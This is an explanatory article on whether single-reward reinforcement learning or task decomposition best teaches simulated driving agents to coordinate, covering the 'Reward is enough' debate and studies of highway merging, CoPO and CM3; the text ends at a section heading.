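# One reward or a divided task: how driving agents learn to coordinate

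## The reward-is-enough hypothesis and the case for dividing the task

A driving agent is a program that controls a vehicle by receiving measurements of the road and returning steering, throttle and brake commands. On a shared road, it must also fit its movements to those of other drivers. Suppose two cars approach a motorway merge, one on the main carriageway and the other on the slip road. Each driver has to hold a lane, match a speed and brake smoothly, which are skills of control that a person could practise alone. The two drivers also have to settle who goes first, and either order works as long as both keep to the same one. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and arriving at one is a skill of coordination.

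Designers have tried two ways of giving a program both control and coordination. Some train it from scratch on a single measure of success and expect both skills to emerge together. Others divide the task, an approach called task decomposition. For example, they teach driving before cooperation, or place hand-written safety rules over whatever the program has learned. The best-known case for the single measure is *Reward is enough* (*Artificial Intelligence*, volume 299, article 103535, 2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind. Its examples are mostly squirrels, kitchen robots and board games rather than driving. But a merge is a fair test of its argument, because merging requires two abilities that an engineer could easily treat as separate problems.

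### Learning from reward, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation O_t (for a car, perhaps its own speed and the positions of nearby vehicles) and takes an action A_t. Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function, A_t = α(H_t), where H_t is the history of observations and actions up to O_t. The environment then produces the next observation, O_{t+1} = ε(H_t, A_t, η_t), where η_t represents chance. The agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

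One number in each observation has a special role. The reward R_t measures progress towards the goal at that moment, and the agent's objective is to make cumulative reward as large as possible. Designers choose how to add it up: over a fixed number of steps, as an average per step, or as a discounted sum,

R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

with γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99 and the agent acts ten times a second, a crash five seconds ahead weighs about 60 per cent as much as a crash now.

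Rewards can be rare. In chess, every reward is zero until the game ends, as Sutton explained to the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview about the article. During the game, the program learns from its value function, a running prediction of the reward still to come. A move that raises the prediction counts as good long before the game ends. Sutton described the value function as an intuitive sense of how well one is doing, and the policy as an intuitive sense of what to do next.

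The boundary between agent and environment matters a good deal for driving. Silver and colleagues define the agent as only the part that makes decisions. Everything else belongs to the environment, including a robot's body, sensors and motors, and any other agents. At the merge, the car's own tyres and the other driver are therefore both part of the environment, and both respond to the agent's commands in ways it has to learn. The formalism doesn't separate control from coordination, so a designer who wants that boundary has to add it.

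In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time. Because the other drivers' behaviour changes as they learn, a manoeuvre that worked early in training may fail later on the same stretch of road. Another problem is credit assignment, which means working out which agent's action caused which part of the outcome. If two cars brake and a third merges safely, it is hard to tell whose braking deserved the reward. Agents are commonly trained through self-play, in which the other agents are copies of the learner and improve in step with it. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way and, as Hanson recalled in the AIhub interview, came to beat Tesauro.

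### What the hypothesis claims

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that one can understand intelligence, and the abilities associated with it, as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". To subserve something is to be a means to it. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because reducing hunger already requires perception to find good nuts, memory for where it buried them, and even some social intelligence to bluff about the hiding places.

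The claim would be trivial if it allowed any reward, since a designer can induce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and say they intend a much stronger claim, that abilities arise implicitly from maximising one of many plain, practical signals. For the merge, such a signal might reward arriving in good time and penalise a crash. If the designer also rewards the car for staying in the middle of its lane, leaving two seconds of headway and opening a gap when a neighbour indicates, the designer has named the abilities in advance. Adding such terms is reward shaping, and a car that drives well under heavy shaping is poor evidence for the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues give an example with a much simpler reward, in which an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. In a world as rich as the natural one, that signal might lead the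 agent to study tides, recruit helpers and found a pebble-collecting corporation.

The main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Earlier research on Go had treated openings, tactics, endgames and "shape" (the local patterns of stones) as separate problems with separate methods, and had found them very hard to combine. AlphaZero had one reward, 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned its skills together from that reward, so they didn't have to be combined afterwards. It discovered new opening sequences, learned to play safe when ahead, and balanced influence against territory in a way that earlier work had never satisfactorily formalised.

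AlphaZero is good evidence that a single reward can integrate many skills, but this may not fully carry over to driving. Silver and colleagues themselves call Go a simple environment. Its rules are complete, a lost game hurts no one, and one player's win is the other's loss. At a merge, both drivers can do well or both can do badly, and AlphaZero never had to settle on a convention with another player.

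The article relies here on an argument about social intelligence, the ability to understand other agents and interact effectively with them. Game theorists often formalise it as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Silver and colleagues instead consider a single agent that maximises its own cumulative reward and treats other agents as part of its environment. An agent that anticipates what others will do typically collects more reward, so they conclude that reward maximisation will produce social intelligence wherever the environment requires it. If the agent cannot tell in advance what strategy another agent follows, it has to behave in a way that works against all the likely ones. If the other agents adapt, it may have to bluff or randomise. Silver and colleagues compare an adaptive agent to a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt.

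They see two advantages over equilibrium. The agent can exploit other agents' mistakes, and its problem has a unique optimal value, whereas a game with partly shared interests can have several equilibria of different value. In an example with invented numbers, going first at the merge is worth 2, going second 1, a stand-off in which both wait 0, and a collision −10. If the other driver goes with probability q, going earns 2(1 − q) − 10q = 2 − 12q on average, and waiting earns q. Going is better when q is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent, and waiting is better above it. The optimal value is therefore unique for any fixed q.

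But q depends on what the other driver learns. Two learners might settle on the main-road car going first, or on the slip-road car going first. They might also each go at random 2/13 of the time. This is also an equilibrium, but a poor one, in which each driver earns about 0.15 and roughly one merge in forty ends in a collision. Maximising reward from one agent's point of view does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. That may depend on chance during training, a rule of the road, or the designer's decision.

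In traffic, capitalising on mistakes can mean cutting in front of timid drivers, which benefits a car that has learned they always brake. The argument gives no reason to expect a socially intelligent agent to be considerate unless its reward accounts for what happens to others.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Discussion of the article tends to conflate three independent claims. The reward hypothesis, which is older than the article, is that a reward signal can express any goal. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with their own hypothesis. Sutton said in the AIhub interview that he took many years to become comfortable with the reward hypothesis, and that he keeps a single-number reward as his "null hypothesis". The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that, once some reward is in place, abilities arise in its service. The third claim is a practical conjecture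 that powerful learning agents, placed in complex environments, will in fact come to show those abilities. When Hanson asked why the article did not explain how an agent builds models of the world, Sutton answered that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution".

Driving experiments can test some of these claims much better than others. If merging well requires coordination, then a policy that earns the highest possible reward coordinates almost by definition, and no pile-up in a simulator could refute that. Experiments can show whether a learner finds such a policy, and how much experience and help it needs. They can also mislead if the simulated task doesn't require coordination. On a motorway where scripted cars always make room, for example, an agent can merge well without learning to coordinate. A set of McGill University lecture slides on the article, also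 titled *Reward is Enough*, presents it as a thought experiment. According to the slides, the natural world is rich enough for reward to be enough, but most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

Silver and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency (how little experience an agent needs). They write that how quickly and how well an agent learns will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's inductive biases (its built-in assumptions), and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also allow a scalar reward to combine weighted objectives, so a sum of progress, comfort and collisions is still one reward, though Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute that a single number is sufficient. Silver and colleagues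 leave open whether an agent should maximise reward directly or break the problem into subgoals, such as predicting value or learning a model of the world. They call this the central question of the field but do not explore it further.

Silver and colleagues make another concession, which may matter most for driving. They accept that some knowledge has to be present from the start. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. In an artificial agent, designers provide this initial knowledge. A car on a public road is in much the same position with regard to pedestrians, so a built-in rule against hitting them would not contradict the article. But Silver and colleagues argue that designers can construct only a limited amount of useful prior knowledge, and that agents must rely more on learning in richer environments.

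### Glukhov's objection, and the authors since

Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, thinks this leaves far too much to learning. His *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) takes up the original article's kitchen robot, which is supposed to acquire perception, motor control and the tact to persuade children to make less mess, all by maximising cleanliness. The robot could equally maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent that, the designer must impose rules, and the more the robot can do, the more rules it needs. Glukhov grants that the constraints can be written into the reward, but then a person has to work them out and check them again whenever a new pet or child arrives. Nor can a robot sensibly learn by trial and error that it must not kill. He also argues that members of a group often gain by breaking a rule, so reward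 alone does not explain why rules and norms exist.

The objection about learning prohibitions by trial is hard to answer for a car, and Silver and colleagues partly concede it in the gazelle passage. The argument about norms seems weaker. A driver who jumps the queue at a merge may be honked at, fined or hit by another car, and all of these consequences belong to the environment as Silver and colleagues define it, though a given simulator may not include them. Glukhov reports no experiment, but he identifies an opposite risk, in the constraints themselves, that any experimenter should check for. If the constraints are tight enough, they will determine the agent's actions most of the time, and what it has learned will hardly matter.

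Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote the article, have since partly changed their position on who sets the reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they still hold that a single signal, optimised very effectively, may be sufficient to induce broadly capable intelligence, but they concede that pursuing one signal does not seem to be a way to get an AI that people can steer reliably. They propose using a neural network as the reward function, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's later satisfaction would adjust the mixture. The optimisation therefore has two levels, with human feedback above and measurements from the environment below. In a footnote they add that the feedback may still be regarded as a singular reward for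 the whole, which preserves the formal hypothesis even though the working system is now divided.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards that measure consequences. An instructor who marks each lane change as good or bad without waiting to see what follows is giving what they call human prejudgement. They think this limits performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater underrates. Collisions, travel time and a passenger's report of feeling sick are "grounded" signals. They expect that people can often correct a wrong reward step by step, though with no guarantee of perfect alignment. On a road, the first sign that the reward needs correcting may be a collision, so Glukhov's objection still applies there.

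Silver and Sutton also admit in their essay that agents like those that mastered Go, StarCraft or the racing game Gran Turismo, which are closed problems with precisely defined rewards, did not make the jump to open-ended reality. This matters for driving research, much of which takes place in simulators. Both men have since founded companies on learning from experience. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's start-up, valued at $5 billion, pursues superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, and according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his cofounder hold that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. That view, coming from a proponent of the reward-is-enough hypothesis, should worry anyone who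 trains a driving policy in simulation and then freezes it.

### Four places to divide a task

The labels "from scratch" and "divided" are too coarse for real systems, because a designer can divide a task in several places and decide on each one independently.

The division of the task is most visible in the terms of the reward. Any designer has to weigh outcomes against each other, such as minutes of delay against a crash. The designer starts to divide the task by rewarding intermediate behaviour as well as outcomes. For example, a reward for every second a car spends in the centre of its lane gives it part of the solution.

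A designer can also divide training into stages, so that the agent learns one skill and then builds on it to learn the next. In staged training, a driving agent might learn on an empty road first and then in traffic. Silver and Sutton describe a similar system with approval. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for mathematical proof, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It had a clear measure of success throughout, but it also had a head start that a policy with random weights lacks.

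The policy may have layers. One component chooses a manoeuvre, such as "merge behind the lorry", and another works the steering and the brakes. Reinforcement learning has long had a similar idea called "options", courses of action that run over many time steps, which Silver and Sutton credit with helping agents to break complex tasks into manageable subgoals. In Sutton's more recent OaK design, the agent would discover its own subgoals, according to a blogger's notes on one of his talks (Gu, 2025, *The Era of Experience*). Layers that the agent discovers are compatible with the hypothesis in its boldest form, but an engineer who gives the agent a fixed list of five manoeuvres has already decomposed the task.

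Last, a designer can put safety rules outside learning altogether. These fixed rules override or filter the policy's choices, and reward doesn't change them. Glukhov demands this kind of guardrail.

Designers also make other choices, especially about what the agent can sense. Glukhov remarks that an agent would never invent lidar, the laser sensor on many self-driving cars, by trial and error. But designers have to choose a driving agent's sensors under either approach, so this choice is not a difference between them.

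A system can learn from a single reward and still have its task divided elsewhere. In an invented example, a car receives a reward of +1 for a completed merge, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It has one network with random initial weights and trains in full traffic from the first day, so its reward, training order and layers are all undivided. The engineer then adds a rule that keeps the car in its lane if the network asks to change lanes and the gap is shorter than 15 metres. Refusals carry no penalty, so the network can collect its reward by asking at every time step until the gap is long enough. The training log will show safe merges from one sparse reward, although the rule judges when there is room, which is most of the coordination in a merge. Researchers can check what the network has learned by counting how often the rule blocks a request, or by switching the rule off in a simulator,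 where this network would steer into the first car alongside it.

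## Highway merging learned from scratch with a reward that counts other drivers

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) cite Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, published the same year, as the inspiration for their motorway-merging experiment in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*. They train their cars from scratch on a single reward and "expect them to master the basics of highway driving" while also learning to work together, rather than treating driving and coordination as separate problems. In the main tests, a simulated person drives the car on the slip road. The learning cars are already on the motorway and gain nothing from letting it in unless their reward includes a benefit for doing so. The experiment therefore tests what to put into a reward at least as much as whether one reward is enough.

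### A merge that one car cannot arrange

Four learning cars share the motorway with twenty simulated human drivers, and another vehicle comes down the slip road at about 24 metres per second (86 km/h). An episode lasts 18 seconds. Vehicles cannot stop in this simulator, so a merging car that finds no gap runs into the barrier at the end of the slip road. Toghi and colleagues chose starting positions to exclude episodes in which the merge was easy or impossible whatever the learning cars did. They also arranged the traffic so that no learning car could open a large enough gap without help from the others.

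The human drivers follow two standard formulas from traffic research. The Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, its preferred speed v₀ and the gap d to the car in front:

acceleration = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d*/d)²]

Here d* is the gap the driver wants. It is the sum of a minimum distance, the driver's speed times a preferred time gap, and an extra allowance when the car is closing in on the one ahead. Toghi and colleagues use a minimum distance of 1 metre and a time gap of half a second. At a steady 25 metres per second, d* is 1 + 25 × 0.5 = 13.5 metres. A car 4.5 metres long would fit into that gap with 4.5 metres to spare at each end.

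A second model, MOBIL, governs lane changes. A driver changes lane only if the new follower would not have to brake too hard and the change brings a large enough gain in acceleration. That gain includes the effect on the followers in both lanes, weighted by a politeness factor. Toghi and colleagues draw the factor from data on how much real people care about others' interests.

Neither formula makes a driver on the motorway slow down for someone still on the slip road. Politeness matters only when a driver is considering a lane change. The learning cars have to create the gap themselves, and Toghi and colleagues report that the cars learned not to rely on human drivers for it.

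### One reward with four ingredients

Social psychologists measure how much a person weighs other people's interests with an angle, the social value orientation. Toghi and colleagues use it to define the reward R of car i:

R_i = r_i cos φ + r_i⁻ sin φ

The angle φ sets how much weight the car gives to its own reward, r_i, and to the reward of the others, r_i⁻. At 0° only its own reward counts, at 90° only the others' reward counts, and at 45° the two have equal weight.

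Toghi and colleagues then divide the others into autonomous cars (numbered j) and human-driven ones (numbered k), with a second angle θ to set the balance between them:

R_i = cos φ · r_i + sin φ · [sin θ · Σ_j (r_ij^AV + r_j^M) + cos θ · Σ_k (r_ik^HV + r_k^M)]

The egoistic term r_i rewards distance travelled and average speed, and penalizes changes in acceleration. The cooperative term r^AV measures how well the other autonomous cars are doing. The sympathetic term r^HV does the same for human drivers, for example through their speed, and gives less weight to those further away. The mission term r^M is ½ when the merging car merges successfully and 0 otherwise.

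An example with invented numbers shows what the angle does. A human driver wants to merge, θ is 45°, and one learning car can hold its speed or slow down. If it holds its speed, its own driving reward is 1.0 and everyone else's total 1.0, but the merge fails. If it slows down, its own driving reward is 0.8 and the others' total drops to 0.9 because the cars behind must also slow, but the merge succeeds and adds 0.5.

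| Angle φ | Reward for holding speed | Reward for slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 45° | 0.71 + 0.50 = 1.21 | 0.57 + 0.70 = 1.27 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.99 |

In this example, the car does better by slowing down once the angle reaches about 35°. The merge counts for much more in the actual experiment, where the mission term, according to Toghi and colleagues, has an effect an order of magnitude larger than the rest of the reward and dominates training. If the driving terms in the example shrink to a tenth of their size, the threshold falls to about 3°. A slight concern for others is then enough, because most of it takes the form of a bonus for the merge.

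The bonus is part of the bracketed term multiplied by sin φ. When φ is 0°, that term is zero, so an egoistic car gets no bonus when another car merges.

### Training the cars in turn

Each learning car receives the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles, their last ten manoeuvres, and a flag showing which are autonomous. The cars share sensor readings by radio, but not their intended manoeuvres. At each step, a car chooses one of five manoeuvres: move left, move right, accelerate, decelerate or carry on. A hand-written feedback controller then operates the steering and throttle.

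The learning method is deep Q-learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward a car can expect after choosing manoeuvre a in situation s, and the car normally takes the manoeuvre with the highest estimate. Each training update moves the estimate closer to

R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best manoeuvre in the next situation. The discount factor γ is 0.95. The algorithm stores experience in a large buffer and learns from random samples of it.

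Stored experience goes out of date as the other cars learn. Toghi and colleagues therefore train one car for four updates while the others stay frozen, then copy its new weights to the rest and move on to the next car. All four cars follow the same policy as a result, which makes this partly self-play, although the twenty simulated human drivers never learn.

The buffer also contains few steps that show the merge, because nearly all of an episode is ordinary cruising. Toghi and colleagues therefore choose samples according to their distance from the merge point, to balance merging and cruising. They found that this worked better than the usual method of prioritising samples by reward. They give the length of training as 15,000 episodes in the text and 10,000 in the list of settings. They tested the trained policies on 2,000 new episodes with a wider range of starting positions.

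### What the altruistic cars achieved

The main comparison is between three groups of cars with different rewards. The first group is egoistic (φ = 0°), the second has a reward that counts other autonomous cars but not human drivers (θ = 90°), and the third has a reward that counts both equally (θ = 45°). With a human driver on the slip road, the merge failed in most episodes for the first two groups and far less often for the third. To check whether the cautious model of the human driver caused the failures, Toghi and colleagues repeated the test with an autonomous car on the slip road, which took more risks. It still failed to merge in more than a third of episodes when the other cars were egoistic.

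Most of the crashes were failed merges that ended at the barrier. Toghi and colleagues separately counted the crashes that had nothing to do with the merging car, and concluded from these that the cars in every group could drive well enough. The same training that taught the cars to coordinate also seems to have taught them basic driving, at the level of choosing manoeuvres.

However, when θ is 90°, cos θ is zero, which removes the bonus for a human driver's merge as well as the sympathy for human drivers' speed. As the formula stands, the cars in both unsuccessful groups earned nothing when a human driver merged. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment whether broader sympathy was useful or whether it was enough to reward cars for the merge. A group of otherwise selfish cars with the merge bonus would have settled this, but Toghi and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

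They then trained many agents with different values of the angle φ to find the best value. They scored each agent by weighting equally the percentage of episodes with a crash and the percentage with a failed merge, and the best value was between the two extremes. Since a failed merge nearly always ends in a crash, the two percentages measure almost the same thing.

The clearest results come from a test of how many altruistic cars the merge requires. With only one altruistic car in the group, 74.4 per cent of merges failed and 74.5 per cent of episodes contained a crash. When the whole group was altruistic, those rates fell to 12.2 and 12.8 per cent, and the average distance travelled rose from 268.5 to 334.4 metres. The gap is partly a result of the design, because Toghi and colleagues built the scenario so that one car could not manage alone. The results confirm that the scenario works as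 intended and that four cars with no way to announce their plans learned to act together.

In one illustrated episode, an autonomous car slows down, moves left to open a space, and returns to the right once a human driver blocks its new lane. Meanwhile, the other autonomous cars speed up. Making room delayed some of the traffic behind, but both human-driven and autonomous vehicles travelled further on average than among egoistic cars, perhaps partly because fewer journeys ended at the barrier.

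The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences. In separate tests of the network's inputs, between 1.7 and 5.0 per cent of merges failed, and Toghi and colleagues do not explain why this is far below 12.2 per cent. In one of these tests, giving the network a dedicated entry for the merging car cut failed merges from 4.2 to 1.7 per cent, so it helped to show the cars which vehicle mattered.

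### How much the designers had already decided

The hand-written controller steered these cars, so "the basics of driving" here means choosing when to change lane and when to change speed. This is a layered policy with five manoeuvres that the designers fixed in advance. That makes learning control and coordination together much easier than it would be for a network that had to work the wheel and the pedals.

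The cars trained in full traffic from the first episode, rather than in stages. But sampling by distance from the merge point builds in the designers' knowledge of where on the road cars coordinate. The choice of starting positions also builds in some of their knowledge, because it excludes episodes that would have taught the cars little.

Whether a reward with social terms is still generic depends on whose success it is meant to measure. If the goal is for one car to travel quickly and smoothly, the social terms are an addition that steers it towards an extra skill. If the goal is for everyone on that stretch of road to get through, other drivers' progress is part of the result, and a reward that left it out would measure the wrong thing. In either case, the formula has no term that rewards a car for slowing down, changing lane or leaving a gap.

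The cars learned those moves on their own, so the social terms in the reward seem compatible with the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues had already allowed a reward to combine weighted objectives.

Like a win in Go, the merge bonus rewards an outcome, but it is harder to call generic because it rewards the one event on this road that requires coordination. A different road would need a different bonus. The designers also chose φ by comparing the crashes and failed merges of agents they had already trained, so much of the information about how considerate a car should be came from that search rather than from the learning itself.

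The main gap in the evidence is that Toghi and colleagues never trained the alternative they had declined, in which cars learn to drive before they learn to coordinate. Their experiments vary the reward, the number of altruists and the network's inputs, but every car learns driving and coordination together. The study is good evidence that the content of the reward matters, since the same algorithm produced cars that either stranded the merging driver or let the driver in, depending on the reward. It does not show whether cars that learned to drive first would have merged better, worse or sooner.

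In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) still train from scratch with what they call a "well-engineered" reward, but they add a fixed safety rule that was missing from the group's 2021 study. For each manoeuvre the policy chooses, the rule estimates the time to a collision over the next few steps. If that time is too short, the rule blocks the manoeuvre and the car takes the remaining one with the highest learned value. During training, the blocked choice also goes into the buffer with a penalty, so the network can learn from it. They also compare learning the merge from scratch with teaching the cars to drive first, a comparison the 2021 study lacked.

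Valiente and colleagues also show how much the simulated humans affect what the cars learn. They define aggressive, moderate and conservative drivers by adjusting the two traffic formulas. At 25 metres per second, the desired gap is 13.5 metres for aggressive drivers, as in the 2021 study, and 6 + 25 × 3 = 81 metres for conservative drivers. Cars trained among conservative drivers did worst when they met aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think the conservative drivers had always given way, so the cars had learned to rely on that. Training among moderate or mixed drivers produced the most adaptable cars.

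### Letting training set the weight on others

Finding a good angle by training one set of cars after another is slow. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, instead adjust the angle during training. Their method, CoPO, is meant for simulating traffic. They treat traffic as one of many systems, like flocks of birds, in which each member follows its own goal and the group's behaviour emerges from their interactions.

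CoPO leaves more to learning than the merging study. Every vehicle on the road is a learner, with no scripted human drivers, and the network controls steering and acceleration directly. The basic reward is also simpler, with no separate bonus for letting another car through. Peng and colleagues explain in the appendix to *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System* that a car earns reward for progress towards its destination, plus a final reward or penalty that depends on whether it arrived, crashed or left the road.

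The social part uses the same formula as before, with a narrower idea of who the others are:

r_i^C = r_i cos φ + r_i^N sin φ

The neighbourhood reward r_i^N is the average reward of the cars within 10 metres. Peng and colleagues let φ run from −90° to 90°, and the reward of a car at −90° would rise as its neighbours' average reward fell. Each car draws its own φ from a normal distribution whose mean starts at zero, and training adjusts both the mean and the spread.

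A round of training begins with the cars driving for 1,024 steps under the current policy, which they all share. Three networks predict future reward for the individual car, for its neighbourhood and for the whole population. By comparing these predictions with what happened, the algorithm computes an advantage for each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. It then mixes the individual advantage A^I and the neighbourhood advantage A^N:

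A^C = A^I cos φ + A^N sin φ

At the lower level, the algorithm makes actions with a high A^C more likely. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. This step updates the policy network's weights, now written θ, from θ_old to θ_new.

At the upper level, the algorithm adjusts the distribution of φ to raise J^G, the total reward of all the cars. The angle affects that total only through the policy, so the calculation uses the chain rule:

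dJ^G/dφ = (dJ^G/dθ_new) × (dθ_new/dφ)

The first factor measures how a change in the policy would affect the whole population. The second measures how the latest policy update would have differed with a slightly different φ, which depends on how A^C changes with the angle:

dA^C/dφ = −A^I sin φ + A^N cos φ

At φ = 0 this is A^N, so a selfish population will start becoming more considerate if actions that help the neighbours also tend to help traffic as a whole. The algorithm then discards the old data and starts another round. According to the appendix, the average φ rose gradually during training, at different speeds on different roads, while the spread between cars shrank.

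### Results on five kinds of road

Peng and colleagues tested CoPO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on five layouts. The roundabout has two lanes and starts with 40 cars. The intersection has 30 cars, no traffic lights, and allows U-turns. At the tollgate, 40 cars have to queue and then stop for three seconds. At the bottleneck, 20 cars have to pass through a narrow section. The parking lot has eight spaces and ten cars, which may reverse to make room. New cars replace those that finish or crash. A wreck stays in place for two seconds, and hitting it counts as another failure.

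There were three baselines. In independent policy optimisation (IPO), every car maximises only its own reward. Mean-field policy optimisation (MFPO) also gives the value network the average state of nearby cars. Curriculum learning (CL) starts with a quarter of the traffic and adds the rest in three steps. Peng and colleagues trained each method for about a million simulator steps, or more than 2,000 hours of driving across all the cars, and repeated each experiment eight times. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination.

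| Road | IPO | MFPO | CL | CoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 64.3 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 67.7 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 81.1 | 73.7 | 86.1 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 | 65.0 |

CoPO came first everywhere. It beat the selfish cars by about three points at the roundabout, which is within the variation between runs, and by more than 18 points at the intersection. Cars at the intersection have to settle who goes first without signals, and cars trained with the other methods tended to rush into the middle and jam it. CoPO's cars learned to yield and queue, though some also learned to cut in.

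The selfish cars in CoPO's traffic did better than one might expect after the merging study, probably because they had more to lose from a crash. Toghi and colleagues' egoistic cars lost little when another car hit the barrier. In CoPO, a collision ends a car's own journey and its chance of further reward, so yielding can be in its own interest. Self-interest alone can produce some coordination when a crash harms everyone involved.

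The evidence on safety is thinner. Peng and colleagues count the critical failures in each episode and report a substantial improvement with CoPO, but their charts are scaled between the worst and best episodes, and they give no crash counts. The success rates still limit any claim, because about one car in five failed to get across the intersection even with CoPO. That failure rate may be acceptable in research on simulated crowds, but it would be far too high on a real street.

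Peng and colleagues also varied the reward. When they trained each car on the average reward of the entire population, the success rate was zero on all five roads. This is probably the most generic reward for traffic as a whole, and it failed because of credit assignment, since one car's actions barely change an average over dozens of cars. Much longer training might have helped, but with this amount the cars needed a reward closer to the effects of their own actions. Training on the neighbours' reward alone worked moderately well on most roads, but in the parking lot success fell to 6.3 per cent, presumably because a car that got no reward for its own progress had little reason to park. As in the merging study, the best results came from mixing a car's own reward with its neighbours'.

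Learning the angle may not explain all of CoPO's lead. In another test, Peng and colleagues kept φ close to zero throughout, which should make the cars almost as selfish as those trained with IPO. Yet these cars scored 60.5 per cent at the tollgate, compared with 82.9 per cent for IPO, and 70.2 per cent at the intersection, compared with 60.5 per cent for IPO. Such large differences between two nearly identical rewards suggest that other details of the training matter too.

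With CoPO, designers no longer pick the angle, but they still choose the 10-metre neighbourhood, how the two rewards combine, and the population's total reward as the objective. The curriculum baseline is the closest either 2021 study comes to a divided task, and it beat IPO only at the intersection. This result is weak evidence about teaching driving separately, because even the first phase had several cars on the road and only part of the training was in full traffic.

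Cars that learn only among copies of themselves may do badly among other drivers, so Peng and colleagues replaced some of the cars with rule-based drivers. With a quarter of the cars replaced, IPO's success rate at the tollgate fell from 82.9 to 43.6 per cent, while CoPO's barely changed. But in the parking lot, with three quarters replaced, CoPO's success rate fell from 65.0 to 38.5 per cent, below IPO's 49.7.

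*Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) improves coordination in the same simulator by changing what the network learns to represent. Each car's network learns to reconstruct information about the other cars and the wider scene that is available only during training. The paper's main results do not include CoPO and its set-up differs, so its success rates cannot be compared directly with CoPO's. Its test of crowding is still relevant to both 2021 studies. With four cars at the intersection, a standard multi-agent version of PPO succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as the new method. With 48 cars, PPO's success rate fell to 33.5 per cent, with very large differences between runs, while the two versions of the new method reached 86.6 and 91.0 per cent.

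## Learning to drive first and to cooperate second

*CM3* (Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2018) is a project by researchers from Georgia Tech, Honda and Toyota. It trains one agent alone until it can reach its own goal, then places several such agents together so they learn to let each other through. In its driving task, two cars in neighbouring lanes must cross paths on a short stretch of road. Three years later, Toghi and colleagues chose not to teach their cars to drive before teaching them to coordinate.

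### From one car to several

In the first stage, the designers remove every other agent from the simulation and drop the parts of the reward that involve other agents, such as the penalty for hitting another car. This leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. The simulator picks a new goal at random in each episode (for a car, one of four lanes), so one network learns to reach all the goals.

Training involves two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor π¹ is the policy, and it chooses an action based on the agent's goal and its observation of itself. For a car, that observation is its speed, its sideways distance from the goal lane and the distance left to drive. The critic Q¹ estimates the future reward of each action. Yang and colleagues call the trained policy greedy, meaning that it is the best policy for an agent alone on the road.

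In the second stage, several copies of the agent share the road and the collision penalty returns. The agents now need to see each other, so Yang and colleagues enlarge the network, a step they call function augmentation. They add a module that processes what the agent sees of the others. For a car, this is a grid reaching 15 metres ahead and behind, which marks the occupied cells and the relative speeds of the vehicles in them. The module's output enters one hidden layer of the old network, which then computes

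h = f(W¹h_prev + W²h_others)

Here h_prev is the output of the preceding layer, h_others is the output of the new module, and f is the layer's non-linear function. The weights W¹ come from the first stage and continue to change in the second, while the weights W² are new. The car can therefore find its lane from the first episode of the second stage, and training adjusts how it responds to other cars. The critic is extended in the same way and takes the whole situation as input during training, while each car acts only on its own observations.

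The method divides the task mostly by when each part is learned. The reward has no term for yielding or opening a gap. However, the second stage maximises the sum of all the agents' rewards, which corresponds to an angle of 45° in the social value orientation, so the designers did decide that each car should give the others' rewards as much weight as its own.

### Why solo practice might help cars find cooperation

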